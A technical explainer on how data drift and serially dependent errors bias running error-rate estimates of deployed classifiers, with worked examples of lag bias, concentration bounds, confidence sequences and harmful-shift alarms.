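# How changing data distorts running estimates of a model's error rate

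## Running error estimates, the i.i.d. assumption and the kinds of drift

A running error estimate measures how often a predictive model is wrong, and a monitor updates it each time the true answer to another prediction comes in. People who operate models use it to judge whether a model is still fit for use and when to retrain it. The estimate is a simple average of zeros for correct predictions and ones for errors, but it can be hard to interpret because the predictions come from different times, and the model's error rate may have changed between them.

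Suppose a bank uses a classifier to flag fraudulent card payments. The classifier makes a prediction for payment number t, and once the bank learns whether the payment was fraudulent, it can record a loss e(t), which is 1 if the classifier was wrong and 0 if it was right. For now, we assume the bank learns this immediately. The bank wants to know the current error rate, p(t), which is the probability that the classifier errs on a payment from today's distribution of payments. It can't observe p(t) directly, because payment number t yields only a single 0 or 1. It therefore has to pool outcomes from different moments, which makes sense only to the extent that those moments are similar.

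The usual way to keep a running estimate of a model's error rate is prequential (short for "predictive sequential") evaluation, also called test-then-train. The model predicts each example before it may learn from it, and the average loss is the prequential error. Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, call this the most common strategy in practice. The alternative is to test the model now and then on a separate labelled set, called a holdout, but this gives only snapshots of the error, and somebody has to keep the set up to date.

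### Three ways to average

*On evaluating stream learning algorithms* (Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues, 2012) describes three versions of the prequential error, which differ only in how much weight they give to old outcomes.

The full-history average counts every outcome equally:

F(t) = [e(1) + e(2) + … + e(t)] / t

A monitor can compute the running average error without storing past outcomes. It moves the old average towards each new outcome by a step that shrinks as t grows, using F(t) = F(t−1) + [e(t) − F(t−1)] / t.

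The sliding-window average counts only the W most recent outcomes:

A(t) = [e(t−W+1) + … + e(t)] / W

Each update adds the newest outcome and removes the one that has just left the window: A(t) = A(t−1) + [e(t) − e(t−W)] / W. The monitor must therefore store the last W outcomes. Until the window fills, it divides by the number of outcomes so far.

The fading average multiplies the weight of every old outcome by a fading factor α, a number just below 1, at each step. It keeps a faded sum of losses and a faded count:

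S(t) = e(t) + α·S(t−1)
N(t) = 1 + α·N(t−1)
B(t) = S(t) / N(t)

with S(0) = N(0) = 0. An outcome that is k steps old has weight αᵏ relative to the newest one, and N(t) levels off at 1/(1−α), which is 1,000 for α = 0.999. Two stored numbers suffice, whatever the length of the memory. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation*, give the same scheme in a one-line form, in which the new value is α times the old value plus (1−α) times the new outcome. Started from zero, its weights add up to only 1−αᵗ, so that someone who reads the raw value as an error rate after 1,000 outcomes with α = 0.999 gets a figure about 37% too low. Dividing by N(t) avoids this.

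The sliding-window average equals the full-history average when the window is infinite, and the fading average does when α = 1. Otherwise, the three can differ widely. If the first five outcomes are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, the full-history average is 0.40, a window of four gives 0.50, and a fading factor of 0.5 (far smaller than anyone would use in practice) gives 0.77. Which is closest to the true error rate depends on whether the last two errors occurred by chance or reflect a real change, which can't be determined from the averages alone.

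### What i.i.d. data guarantee

The full-history average is well justified if the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each observation comes from the same distribution and carries no information about the others. The losses of a model that no longer changes are then like flips of a biased coin, each an error with the same probability p. The average of n losses is an unbiased estimate of p with standard deviation √(p(1−p)/n), so halving the standard deviation takes four times as much data. If the true error rate is 10%, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points after 100 outcomes and 0.3 percentage points after 10,000.

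Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a guarantee that does not require knowing p. It belongs to a family of results, the concentration inequalities, that Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, describes as the main statistical tool for controlling how far an estimate strays from the true expectation. For losses between 0 and 1,

P(|average − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2ε²n)

Gama and colleagues ask how many outcomes it takes to be within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Setting ε = 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives

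n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) = 3.689 / 0.0002 ≈ 18,444

(The exact solution is 18,444.4, so a pedant would ask for one outcome more.) A margin of half a point would take almost 74,000.

The number is a worst case. With a normal approximation and two standard deviations, 10,000 outcomes are enough when p is 50%, and about 1,900 when p is 5%, because outcomes vary less when errors are rare. However, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) point out in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that classic bounds of this sort hold for a sample size fixed in advance. An operator who watches the estimate all day and reacts the first time it crosses a threshold checks it thousands of times, and the chance that at least one check misleads can be well above 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, which are wider at any single moment.

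So far the model has been fixed. A model that keeps training on the stream usually has a falling error rate, even when the data are i.i.d. Gama and colleagues analyzed the three averages in this case, assuming a consistent learner, meaning one whose error rate gets arbitrarily close to the Bayes error with high probability, given enough independent examples from one unchanging distribution. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach on that distribution, and it is above zero whenever identical inputs can have different labels. They proved that, under these assumptions, the full-history average converges to the Bayes error. The sliding-window average also converges to it if the window is "large enough", and the fading average does so approximately.

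The proof splits the stream after M examples, the point from which the learner's error rate is practically at the Bayes error. The early outcomes can add at most M/t to the full-history average, an amount that vanishes as t grows. The later ones average out to the Bayes error by the law of large numbers. A sliding window eventually drops the early outcomes, and a fading factor makes their weight negligible, but both estimates keep some sampling noise. For example, Waveform, an artificial data set in the experiments of Gama and colleagues, has a Bayes error of 14%. On such data, an estimate from a window of 1,000 outcomes would keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, however long the stream. Because of this noise, the theorems hold only approximately, and only when the estimator's memory is "large enough".

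Gama and colleagues also ran a decision tree that grows one example at a time on Waveform and three other artificial streams, with ten runs on each. The estimates with forgetting converged quickly to the holdout estimate, and the choice of W or α made little difference. A full-history average overestimates such a learner's error because it keeps counting the mistakes the model made when it had barely been trained.

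None of this covers changing data, because the definition of a consistent learner and the appeal to the law of large numbers both assume one fixed distribution. If the distribution changes, there is no single Bayes error to converge to. Gama and colleagues nevertheless cite the theorems in support of using fading factors on non-stationary streams, which seems to go further than the theorems justify. The theorems show only that forgetting does little harm when the distribution stays fixed. The support in the same work for forgetting when the distribution does change comes from experiments on detecting change.

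### Dependence and change are different failures

Data can fail to be i.i.d. because observations depend on each other, or because their distribution changes. People often mention the two in one breath, but they do different damage. All three estimates are weighted averages, with weights w(k) that add up to 1. For a fixed model, and with p(k) for the error probability at step k,

expected value = Σ w(k)·p(k)

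variance = Σ w(k)²·p(k)·(1−p(k)) + 2·Σ w(j)·w(k)·Cov(e(j), e(k)), the second sum running over all pairs j < k

Dependence between observations affects the estimate only through the covariances. For example, a classifier that reads road signs from a camera may err in runs because fog lasts for hours. If fog is as likely next month as it was last month, the overall error rate is constant and the average is centred on it. But a thousand frames from one foggy morning hold much less information than a thousand independent ones. In the extreme case where every outcome occurs ten times in a row, 18,444 outcomes hold as much information as 1,844 independent ones, and the margin grows from one percentage point to about 3.2, though more data would reduce it again.

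When the distribution changes, the expected value of the estimate becomes a weighted average of past error rates, and collecting more past data does not fix this. Podkopaev and Ramdas call the equally weighted version the "running risk". Hoeffding's inequality requires independence and bounded losses but not identical distributions, so after 18,445 independent outcomes from a drifting stream, the full-history average still lies within one percentage point of the running risk with 95% confidence. This guarantee does not extend to the current error rate, which is what the operator wants to know.

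A full-history average weights every loss equally, which, in the words of Prati and de Faria, "assumes an unchanging world". Shuffling the losses of a fixed model leaves this average unchanged, so the average cannot show whether recent losses differ from earlier ones. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) shuffle real data streams to remove existing drift and seasonality before injecting drift of a known kind.

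The border between dependence and change is partly a matter of convention. Fog looks like a change of distribution in two hours of camera footage, but like dependence within a stable climate in ten years of it. As *Evaluation for Regression Analyses on Evolving Data Streams* (2025) describes, stream learning conventionally treats the data as i.i.d. within one "concept" (one state of the distribution) and places every violation in the passage from one concept to another. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018), as its title suggests, objects to treating drifting streams and time series as separate subjects. The convention helps sort kinds of change, but it leaves out dependence within a concept, such as the similarity between successive frames on a foggy morning.

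### What drifts, and how fast

Drift is any change over time in the distribution that generates inputs and labels. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) expresses it as a difference between P(X,Y) at one time and P(X,Y) at another, where X is the input and Y is the label. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues) uses the term more narrowly, primarily for a change in the relation between input and target. The wider definition is more useful here because a shift in any part of the joint distribution can change a model's error rate.

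The inputs, P(X), can change, as when the customers of a business grow older. The class prior, P(Y), which is the share of examples in each class, can change, as when influenza becomes more common in winter. The relation of label to input, P(Y|X), can also change. For example, after a change in tax law, the same tax return may no longer count as compliant. The most common names for a change in the inputs are virtual drift and covariate shift, and the most common name for a change in the relation of label to input is real drift. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) also lists concept shift, conditional shift and population drift as names for real drift. Webb and colleagues use "prior probability shift" for a changed P(Y|X), while Prati and de Faria use it for a changed P(Y).

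A single change can also fall into more than one category. In an example from Webb and colleagues, a factory makes two products in equal numbers, and 10% of each are defective. The factory then cuts one product's defect rate to 5%. The inputs stay the same, but the relation of label to input changes. The class prior also changes, since defects now make up 7.5% of the output instead of 10%. The improved product's share of all defects falls from half to a third.

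Drifts also differ in their shape over time. The table lists the main shapes, with examples from Webb and colleagues, and how each affects a fixed model's error rate. Here p₀ and p₁ are the model's error rates under the old and new distributions.

| Shape | What happens to the distribution | Error rate of a fixed model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | The new one replaces the old one in a single step | Jumps from p₀ to p₁ | A stock market crash |
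| Gradual, as a mixture | Each example comes from the new one with probability f(t), otherwise from the old one, and f(t) rises from 0 to 1 | (1−f(t))·p₀ + f(t)·p₁ | A faulty sensor that alternates with its replacement during tests |
| Incremental | A single distribution moves in many small steps | Moves in small steps, by whatever route | A recession |
| Seasonal | The same distributions return in the same order with a known period | Repeats with that period | The weather over a year |
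| Recurring, without a period | An earlier distribution returns at irregular times | Returns to an earlier value | A phone app that someone uses differently at home and at work |

Whether a drift counts as abrupt depends on the time scale. Cerqueira and colleagues require a width of zero, so the drift must end at the observation where it begins. Webb and colleagues allow any duration up to a limit that suits the application. A software rollout that takes an hour lasts a single time step for a monitor that uses daily averages, but thousands for one that counts each payment.

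Researchers disagree about the line between gradual and incremental drift, and Webb and colleagues note that some of the literature ignores it. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) distinguishes them by the process behind the data: in incremental drift the parameters of one process change a little at each step, whereas in gradual drift an old and a new process exist side by side. The difference matters little for an error estimate. Gradual drift mixes the two processes, which keeps the error rate between p₀ and p₁, while incremental drift may push it above both before bringing it down again. Otherwise, the expected value of the estimate depends only on the path of p(t), and "gradual drift" can refer to any change spread over many steps. In practice, the variance can also differ. If the old and the new sensor alternate in blocks rather than at random from one reading to the next,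 the errors come in runs, and the monitor has to handle dependence as well as drift.

Seasonal drift is recurring drift with a known period. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) gives the example of public transport use on working days and at weekends. The known period makes seasonal drift more predictable than the other shapes. A market crash cannot be predicted this way, and neither can a user's switch from opening an app at home one day to opening it at work the next. Real seasons also mix the shapes, since the change from winter to spring is incremental.

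### When drift moves the error rate

Drift distorts a running estimate only by changing p(t), the model's error rate at time t. For a fixed model, p(t) is calculated by multiplying the probability of each input x at time t by the probability that the model's answer for x is wrong at that time, then summing over all inputs. Virtual drift changes the first probability and real drift changes the second, but either can leave p(t) unchanged.

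Podkopaev and Ramdas call shifts that do not noticeably raise the error benign. Their example has two round clouds of points, one for each class, with centres four standard deviations apart. One class then shrinks from 70% of the data to 30%. A classifier that draws its line halfway between the clouds errs on about 2.3% of each class, so its overall error rate stays at about 2.3%. If it erred more often on one class than on the other, the same shift would change its overall error rate. A drift that lowers the error rate can also distort the estimate. In the factory, an inspector who passes everything has an error rate of 10% before the improvement and 7.5% after it, so an average that still includes the old outcomes is too high.

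Drift in the inputs alone, called virtual drift, can lower a model's accuracy. In *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) introduced virtual and real drift separately into eight artificial and three real data sets, and measured the accuracy of eight kinds of model over 1,000 repetitions. Virtual drift significantly lowered accuracy in all but two cases, a perceptron and a linear support vector machine on one of the artificial sets, where the result was inconclusive. They also show that the error rate is an unreliable sign of whether a model needs replacing. If the labels become noisier, a fixed model's error rises even though no better model exists. The best model can also change while the error of the one in use stays level. An accurate estimate of p(t) therefore shows how often the model errs now, but a flat estimate doesn't prove that the data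 have stayed the same.

If a model keeps learning, p(t) depends on the current version of the model as well as on the current data. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) studied an Adaptive Random Forest, a group of decision trees that keep learning and are replaced one by one when their errors rise. In their artificial stream, the correct label depends on whether the sum of two inputs exceeds a threshold, which they move at a chosen moment. For the largest move they discuss, the error rate should in theory jump immediately by about 50 percentage points, but a standard sliding-window average taken after the change showed a rise of about 2 points.

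To find out what had happened to the rest, Minato and colleagues replayed each stream from the moment of change with parts of the learning switched off. Ordinary updates inside the surviving trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in excess error, and the first replacement of a tree for 0.71%. The forest recovered so fast that the burst of errors filled only a small part of the window. The estimate of 2 points may be roughly right for the forest after recovery, but it understates the damage when the drift struck by a factor of about 25.

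## What a full-history average reports after the error rate changes

Suppose the bank's fraud classifier errs on 5% of payments for 10,000 outcomes. Fraudsters then change their methods overnight, and its error rate jumps to 20%. The classifier itself stays the same, and the outcomes are independent. After m more outcomes, the expected full-history average is

F = (10,000 × 0.05 + m × 0.20) / (10,000 + m) = 0.20 − 1,500 / (10,000 + m)

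The last term is the size of the lag bias, the gap between the expected estimate and the current error rate that arises because old outcomes still count. The 1,500 is the difference between the 2,000 errors that the first 10,000 outcomes would have contained at a 20% error rate and the 500 in the calculation. Later outcomes don't make up this shortfall, so the bias shrinks only because the shortfall is divided by a larger total.

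The table also gives the usual 95% interval, F ± 1.96·√(F(1−F)/t), where t is the total number of outcomes.

| Outcomes since the change | Expected average | Usual 95% interval | Distance below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 4.6% to 5.4% | 15.0 points |
| 1,000 | 6.4% | 5.9% to 6.8% | 13.6 points |
| 10,000 | 12.5% | 12.0% to 13.0% | 7.5 points |
| 40,000 | 17.0% | 16.7% to 17.3% | 3.0 points |
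| 140,000 | 19.0% | 18.8% to 19.2% | 1.0 point |

After 1,000 outcomes at the new rate, the average has risen by only 1.4 points, which an operator could mistake for a bad week. At outcome 20,000, the interval runs from about 12.0% to 13.0%, but the classifier's error rate has never been in that range. By outcome 150,000, the interval is less than half as wide and still excludes 20%. The lag bias shrinks like 1/t, faster than the interval's width, which shrinks like 1/√t, so the interval does reach 20%, but only after about 3.7 million outcomes.

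If the error rate was p₀ for n₀ outcomes and then jumped to p₁, the average needs

m = n₀ · [(p₁ − p₀)/ε − 1]

further outcomes to come within ε of the new rate. With ε at one point this is 14 times the length of the healthy past, so a bank with 100,000 good outcomes behind it would have to wait for 1.4 million.

The full-history average is too high for a learner that improves on stable data and too low after the error rate rises. Gama and colleagues calculated that a margin of one point requires a sample of 18,444 outcomes, but at outcome 18,444 the expected average is 8.1 points below the current error rate.

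The average slows down because each new outcome moves it by only 1/t of the difference between that outcome and the average. An error just after the change raises the average by about 0.0095 points, while an error at outcome 150,000 raises it by about 0.0005. The fraction 1/t shrinks as the history gets longer, whether or not that history is still relevant. The gap between the average and the new error rate also shrinks. With both effects, the expected rise per outcome is 1,500/[t(t−1)], which falls to about a quarter each time t doubles.

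If the error rate stays at 5% for the first 10,000 outcomes and then climbs evenly to 20% at outcome 20,000, the average ends at 8.75%, which is 11.25 points below the current rate. When an even rise begins with the first outcome, the lag bias is half of the total rise so far, and any steady period beforehand makes it larger. The lag bias keeps growing for as long as the rise continues, whereas after a jump it shrinks with time.

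### The average of the past error rates

At outcome 20,000, the interval from 12.0% to 13.0% excludes the current error rate but contains the average of the past error rates. Half of the 20,000 outcomes had an error probability of 5% and half had one of 20%, so that average is 12.5%. The interval is slightly wider than it needs to be for estimating this average.

For independent outcomes, Hoeffding's inequality already guarantees that the estimate stays close to this target. A related result also covers dependent outcomes and models that keep learning. Let q(t) be the probability that the model errs on example t, given everything that happened before: all earlier examples, outcomes and updates to the model. For a fixed model and independent examples, q(t) is just p(t). Now subtract it from the loss:

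d(t) = e(t) − q(t)

The expected value of d(t) given the past is zero, because q(t) is defined as the expected loss given the past. A sequence with this property is a martingale difference sequence if each term also has a finite expected size. Its running sum is a martingale, a process whose expected next value is always its present value. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a forecaster announces q(t), nature reveals e(t), and d(t) is the forecaster's miss. The misses of a forecaster who knows q(t) average out to zero however often the distribution of e(t) changes.

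The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds the probability that the sum of such misses is far from zero. Hoeffding noted in 1963 that his proof for independent variables needed only slight changes to cover martingale differences.

1. Given the past, d(t) can only be −q(t) or 1−q(t), and these values are exactly 1 apart. Hoeffding's lemma, in the conditional form that appears in *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023), then gives E[exp(λ·d(t)) | past] ≤ exp(λ²/8) for every λ > 0. The right-hand side does not contain q(t), so it makes no difference how the error rate has moved.
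2. This bound holds for every possible past. One can therefore replace the factor for the last outcome by exp(λ²/8), then the factor for the one before it, and so on back to the first, which gives E[exp(λ·(d(1) + … + d(n)))] ≤ exp(nλ²/8).
3. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the sum reaches nε is at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε). The best choice is λ = 4ε, which gives exp(−2ε²n). The same bound holds in the other direction.

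Writing Q(n) for the average of q(1) to q(n), the result is

P(|F(n) − Q(n)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2ε²n)

This has exactly the width of the i.i.d. bound. At outcome 20,000 the margin is 0.96 percentage points, however the data have drifted.

Using the exact range of 1 reduces the number of outcomes needed for a margin of one point from 73,778 to 18,445. The larger number comes from a common version of the bound, stated in *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion* (2024), that uses only a limit c on the absolute size of each difference, with c = 1 here. That version is appropriate when the range is 2, as it is for the difference between two losses. *Correcting Split Selection in Online Decision Trees via Anytime-Valid Inference* (2026) uses it for such differences and also allows the expected advantage of one option over the other to vary from step to step.

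The argument also works for a model that trains on the stream, because the model's state is part of the past. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2001) made early use of a learner's own running losses in *On the Generalization Ability of On-Line Learning Algorithms*, which bounds the risk of the models that any online algorithm produces.

Dependence between frames doesn't loosen the bound, even though a thousand frames from one foggy morning hold little information about the long-run error rate, because the bound concerns Q(n) instead. On a foggy morning q(t) is high, because the previous frames reveal the fog, and Q(n) is the average error rate over that morning rather than over all weather conditions. If every outcome occurs ten times in a row, the past determines nine outcomes out of ten, so q(t) is 0 or 1 for those nine. The bound still holds, but it mostly compares outcomes with themselves.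 Estimating the long-run error rate from dependent data requires a further assumption about how quickly the dependence fades.

### Confidence sequences

Like the classic bounds, the bound above holds only for a sample size fixed in advance, so its guarantee doesn't apply to a bank that checks the average after every payment. The law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far averages fluctuate, implies that if someone watches an i.i.d. stream forever, the usual interval is certain to miss the true value at some point.

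Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated the problem with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. They used the normal approximation to compute a lower bound on the probability of heads that should fail 10% of the time. It did when they checked it once at a preset sample size. When they updated it as data arrived, up to 1,000 flips, the share of runs with at least one failure quickly rose above 10%.

The obvious repair, which the researchers also tried, is to divide the permitted failure probability among the checks. If each check gets half the probability of the one before, the interval stops shrinking. Making the shares fall more slowly, in proportion to 1/i² for check number i, avoids this but gives wider intervals than the confidence sequence, the method the researchers preferred.

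A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each t, with a chosen probability that all of them contain their targets at once. The idea goes back to Darling and Robbins in 1967. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, developed versions that need no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and their starting point is close to the proof above. Consider

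M(t) = exp(λ·[d(1) + … + d(t)] − λ²t/8)

with M(0) = 1. By step 1, its expected next value never exceeds its present value. Ville's inequality then gives a probability of at most α that M(t) ever reaches 1/α. (A gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games, and never goes into debt, has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20.) Taking logarithms, we get that with probability at least 1−α,

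F(t) − Q(t) < ln(1/α)/(λt) + λ/8 for every t

This already holds at all times, but the term λ/8 never shrinks. Howard and colleagues therefore combine many values of λ. Their "stitching" method divides time into periods of geometrically growing length, tunes λ to each period and splits α among the periods. Another method averages M(t) over a range of λ. With either method, the margin shrinks nearly as fast as 1/√t.

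They also give a version that adapts to how variable the outcomes are. Let V be the sum of the squared differences between each outcome and the average of the outcomes before it, or 1 if that sum is smaller. For losses between 0 and 1, a 95% confidence sequence is

F(t) ± [1.7·√(V·(ln ln(2V) + 3.8)) + 3.4·ln ln(2V) + 13] / t

In the example, V is about 2,190 at outcome 20,000, and the interval runs from 11.4% to 13.6%. Its margin of 1.07 points is 2.3 times that of the usual interval. Howard and colleagues show that a bound computed numerically can keep the interval less than twice as wide as the usual one over a very wide range of sample sizes, which seems a modest widening for an interval that can be checked at any time.

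Their construction requires "neither independence nor a common mean", and it again estimates Q(t). The same is true of the large-sample version in *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021), which does not need bounded observations. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe, 2021) applies confidence sequences to the difference between two forecasters' scores. This identifies the forecaster who has done better on average so far, though the other may be better now.

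### An alarm for the running risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to decide when a deployed model performs too much worse than it did on its original data. They compare its original risk (its expected loss on the original data distribution) with its running risk, which for the fraud classifier is the average of all error rates since deployment.

Before deployment, the operator estimates the original risk on a labelled holdout and computes an upper confidence bound U. After deployment, each new outcome or batch updates a lower bound L(t) on the running risk, taken from a confidence sequence. The alarm goes off the first time that

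L(t) > U + ε_tol

where ε_tol is the increase that the operator is willing to tolerate. If the running risk has stayed within the tolerance, the alarm can go off only if U is below the original risk or L(t) is above the running risk at some point. Giving each of these failures a probability of at most 2.5% keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%, no matter how long the monitor runs.

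The method requires bounded losses, independent outcomes and true labels for at least some predictions, though the labels may arrive late. It does not restrict the kind of shift. The independence assumption could probably be dropped, because Podkopaev and Ramdas's bound for drifting data holds without it. That bound comes from Howard and colleagues. The target would then be Q(t).

In their first simulation, the two classes form overlapping clouds, and the classifier is optimal when class 1 makes up 25% of the data. They estimated its original risk from 1,000 data points, set the tolerance at five percentage points and changed class 1's share to 20 values between 10% and 90%. For each value, they ran the test 250 times on up to 2,000 new data points. Larger harmful shifts triggered the alarm after fewer data points, and bounds that adapt to the variance detected them more often than Hoeffding's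 did.

In a second simulation, the share of class 1 rose from 25% to 85%, increasing by ten points after every 200 examples. The alarm consistently detected the harm. The original error rate is 12.7%, so the tolerated level is 17.7%. The set-up implies that the current error rate passes this level at outcome 401, but the running risk passes it only around outcome 945. As long as both bounds are correct, the alarm cannot go off before then.

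In one test of image classifiers, a small network trained on clean handwritten digits received either clean or corrupted digits, and the alarm had a tolerance of ten points. Clean digits did not trigger the alarm. Of the corruptions shown, only shifting the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest to a person. Retraining the network several times gave the same result. In another test, a classifier of everyday images returned a set of possible labels, and the loss was 1 when the set did not contain the true label. Only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently triggered an alarm.

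For comparison, Podkopaev and Ramdas ran conformal test martingales, which look for any departure from i.i.d. data. The only drifts these detected consistently were sharp ones. They also behaved much the same under a slow drift that did little harm and one that did a lot, which is a serious weakness for an operator who cares about errors. An alarm based on the running risk measures the right kind of quantity, though over too long a period.

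The open-source library MAPIE now implements the alarm. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends it to models that adapt while in use. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, by Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), supplements a few true labels with synthetic ones. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, by Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, describes a method that needs no labels after deployment.

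### Why a long healthy past delays the alarm

The running risk has the same lag bias as the full-history average, since it is what that average estimates. With n₀ outcomes at the original error rate before a jump of size Δ, the running risk exceeds the tolerance only after

m = n₀ · ε_tol / (Δ − ε_tol)

further outcomes. For the fraud classifier, with a tolerance of five points, that is 5,000 outcomes. A monitor with perfect knowledge of every past error rate would have to wait just as long, and after a healthy past of 100,000 outcomes the wait would be 50,000.

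Statistical uncertainty adds to the delay. Suppose the bank estimates the original error rate from 10,000 labelled payments using Hoeffding's bound, and uses the formula above for L(t). The alarm would then typically come about 9,800 outcomes after the change. If the error rate had been 20% from the first day of deployment, the alarm would have come after about 700 outcomes. The bank would wait 14 times as long to detect the same deterioration because the model had previously worked well.

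Timans and colleagues try to monitor the current risk instead. Their null hypothesis is that q(t) stays at or below a limit ε at every step, and their test is a bet against it. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each outcome multiplies that wealth by 1 + λ(t)·[e(t) − ε]. The test raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/δ. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of this ever happening is at most δ, by Ville's inequality.

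This hypothesis is better for a monitor, but past data can still affect the size of the bets. The paper's rule sets λ(t) to zero whenever the average of past losses is below ε. With ε at 10% and an average over the full history, the bettor in the fraud example would typically place no bets until 5,000 outcomes after the change, when that average passes 10%. A bettor who kept betting at a fixed rate would do no better, because 10,000 healthy outcomes would have used up nearly all the wealth. The paper's analysis gives a worst-case delay that grows with the time before the change.

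Timans and colleagues use only recent outcomes to shorten the delay. In one experiment, they fed an image classifier a growing share of pictures from a different data set and monitored how often an outlier detector was wrong over a window of 50 steps. A plain running average followed the true risk well but raised too many false alarms. The betting tests kept false alarms under control but took longer to react.

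Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another way to limit the influence of past outcomes, which is to start a new test at every outcome and raise the alarm as soon as any test does. A test that starts right at the change includes no outcomes from before it. But the guarantee is weaker. It no longer keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm small, and only ensures that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ outcomes, which is 20 for δ = 5%. To guarantee an average of at least 100,000 outcomes, each test would need δ = 0.00001, and would therefore need stronger evidence before raising an alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also tries to find a change point, and the expected delay of its method depends inversely on how much the risk has increased.

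## Mixing assumptions: what they repair and what they leave

The bounds on the running risk allow for dependent outcomes, but they don't cover a long-run error rate, such as a road-sign classifier's error rate across all weather. Estimating the long-run rate requires a mixing assumption, which limits how long the weather in one frame can help predict later frames.

### When errors come in runs

Suppose the classifier errs on 10% of frames in the long run, but its errors cluster. The probability of an error is 91% if the previous frame was an error and 1% if it was correct. Runs of errors then last about 11 frames on average, and runs of correct answers last 100. The correlation between outcomes d frames apart is 0.9ᵈ.

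Let v be the variance of one outcome, p(1−p), and ρ(d) the correlation between outcomes d steps apart. The average of n outcomes has n variance terms of v/n² each. There are also n−d pairs at each distance d, and every pair adds 2·v·ρ(d)/n². The total is

Var = (v/n) · [1 + 2·Σ (1 − d/n)·ρ(d)], with d running from 1 to n−1

For independent outcomes the bracket is 1. If ρ(d) = ρᵈ and n is large, the geometric series turns the bracket into

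1 + 2ρ/(1−ρ) = (1+ρ)/(1−ρ)

With ρ = 0.9 this is 1.9/0.1 = 19. The sample is worth n/19 independent outcomes, and the interval should be √19, or about 4.4, times as wide as usual. (For small n the factor is a little lower: 18.8 for 1,000 frames and 17.2 for 100.)

After 10,000 frames, the usual 95% interval, which ignores the correlation, would be the average plus or minus 0.6 percentage points, but the correct margin is 2.6 points. The usual interval therefore contains the long-run error rate only about 35% of the time.

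A faster camera doesn't help, because doubling the frame rate raises the correlation between successive frames to √0.9, or about 0.949, and the factor to 38, so each frame contributes half as much information. Filming for longer reduces the variance, which still falls like 1/n as long as the correlations fade fast enough to have a finite sum. If ρ(d) fell only like 1/√d, halving the standard deviation would take 16 times as much data instead of four times.

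### Two mixing coefficients

Correlations compare outcomes in pairs. A guarantee like Hoeffding's needs more: the whole distant future has to be nearly independent of the whole past. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes*, define two standard measures of how far a process is from this. Let B be the history up to some time n, and A any event that lies at least k steps later. Then

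β(k) = sup over n of E_B [ sup over A of |P(A | B) − P(A)| ]

φ(k) = sup over A and B of |P(A | B) − P(A)|

The coefficients β(k) and φ(k) both measure how much knowledge of the past can change the probability of an event at least k steps ahead. β(k) averages the largest such change over all histories, whereas φ(k) uses the history for which it is greatest. A process is β-mixing if β(k) goes to zero as k grows, and φ-mixing if φ(k) does. Since β(k) is never larger than φ(k), β-mixing is the weaker assumption.

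For the camera, β(k) = 0.18 × 0.9ᵏ and φ(k) = 0.9 × 0.9ᵏ. Ten frames ahead, they are 0.06 and 0.31. The difference is large because φ depends on the worst history, one that ends in an error, and only a tenth of histories end that way. Both coefficients shrink exponentially here. In algebraic mixing, the other case theorists usually study, they shrink more slowly, as a negative power of k.

We know the camera's coefficients because we invented the example. *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion* points out that for an unknown process, there is no practical way to find the mixing rate or even to determine whether the process mixes. The exceptions are processes with a known structure, such as Gaussian or Markov processes (in a Markov process, the future depends on the past only through the present state).

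### Cutting the sequence into blocks

Mixing lets a mathematician replace dependent data with independent data at a known penalty. The usual method goes back to Bernstein in 1927. Mohri and Rostamizadeh build on Yu's 1994 version in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*.

1. Cut n = 2aμ outcomes into 2μ consecutive blocks of length a, and put the odd-numbered blocks in one group and the even-numbered ones in another. Within a group, neighbouring blocks are separated by a gap of a outcomes.
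2. Replace the μ blocks in a group by independent blocks that have the same distribution inside. By Yu's lemma, this changes the probability of any event by at most (μ−1)β(a), which is one β(a) for each gap.
3. The averages of the new blocks are independent and lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies with μ in place of n, and the group's average misses p by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2ε²μ).
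4. If the average of all outcomes misses by ε, then at least one group's average must miss by as much. Adding the two failure probabilities gives

P(|average − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 4·exp(−2ε²μ) + 2(μ−1)β(a)

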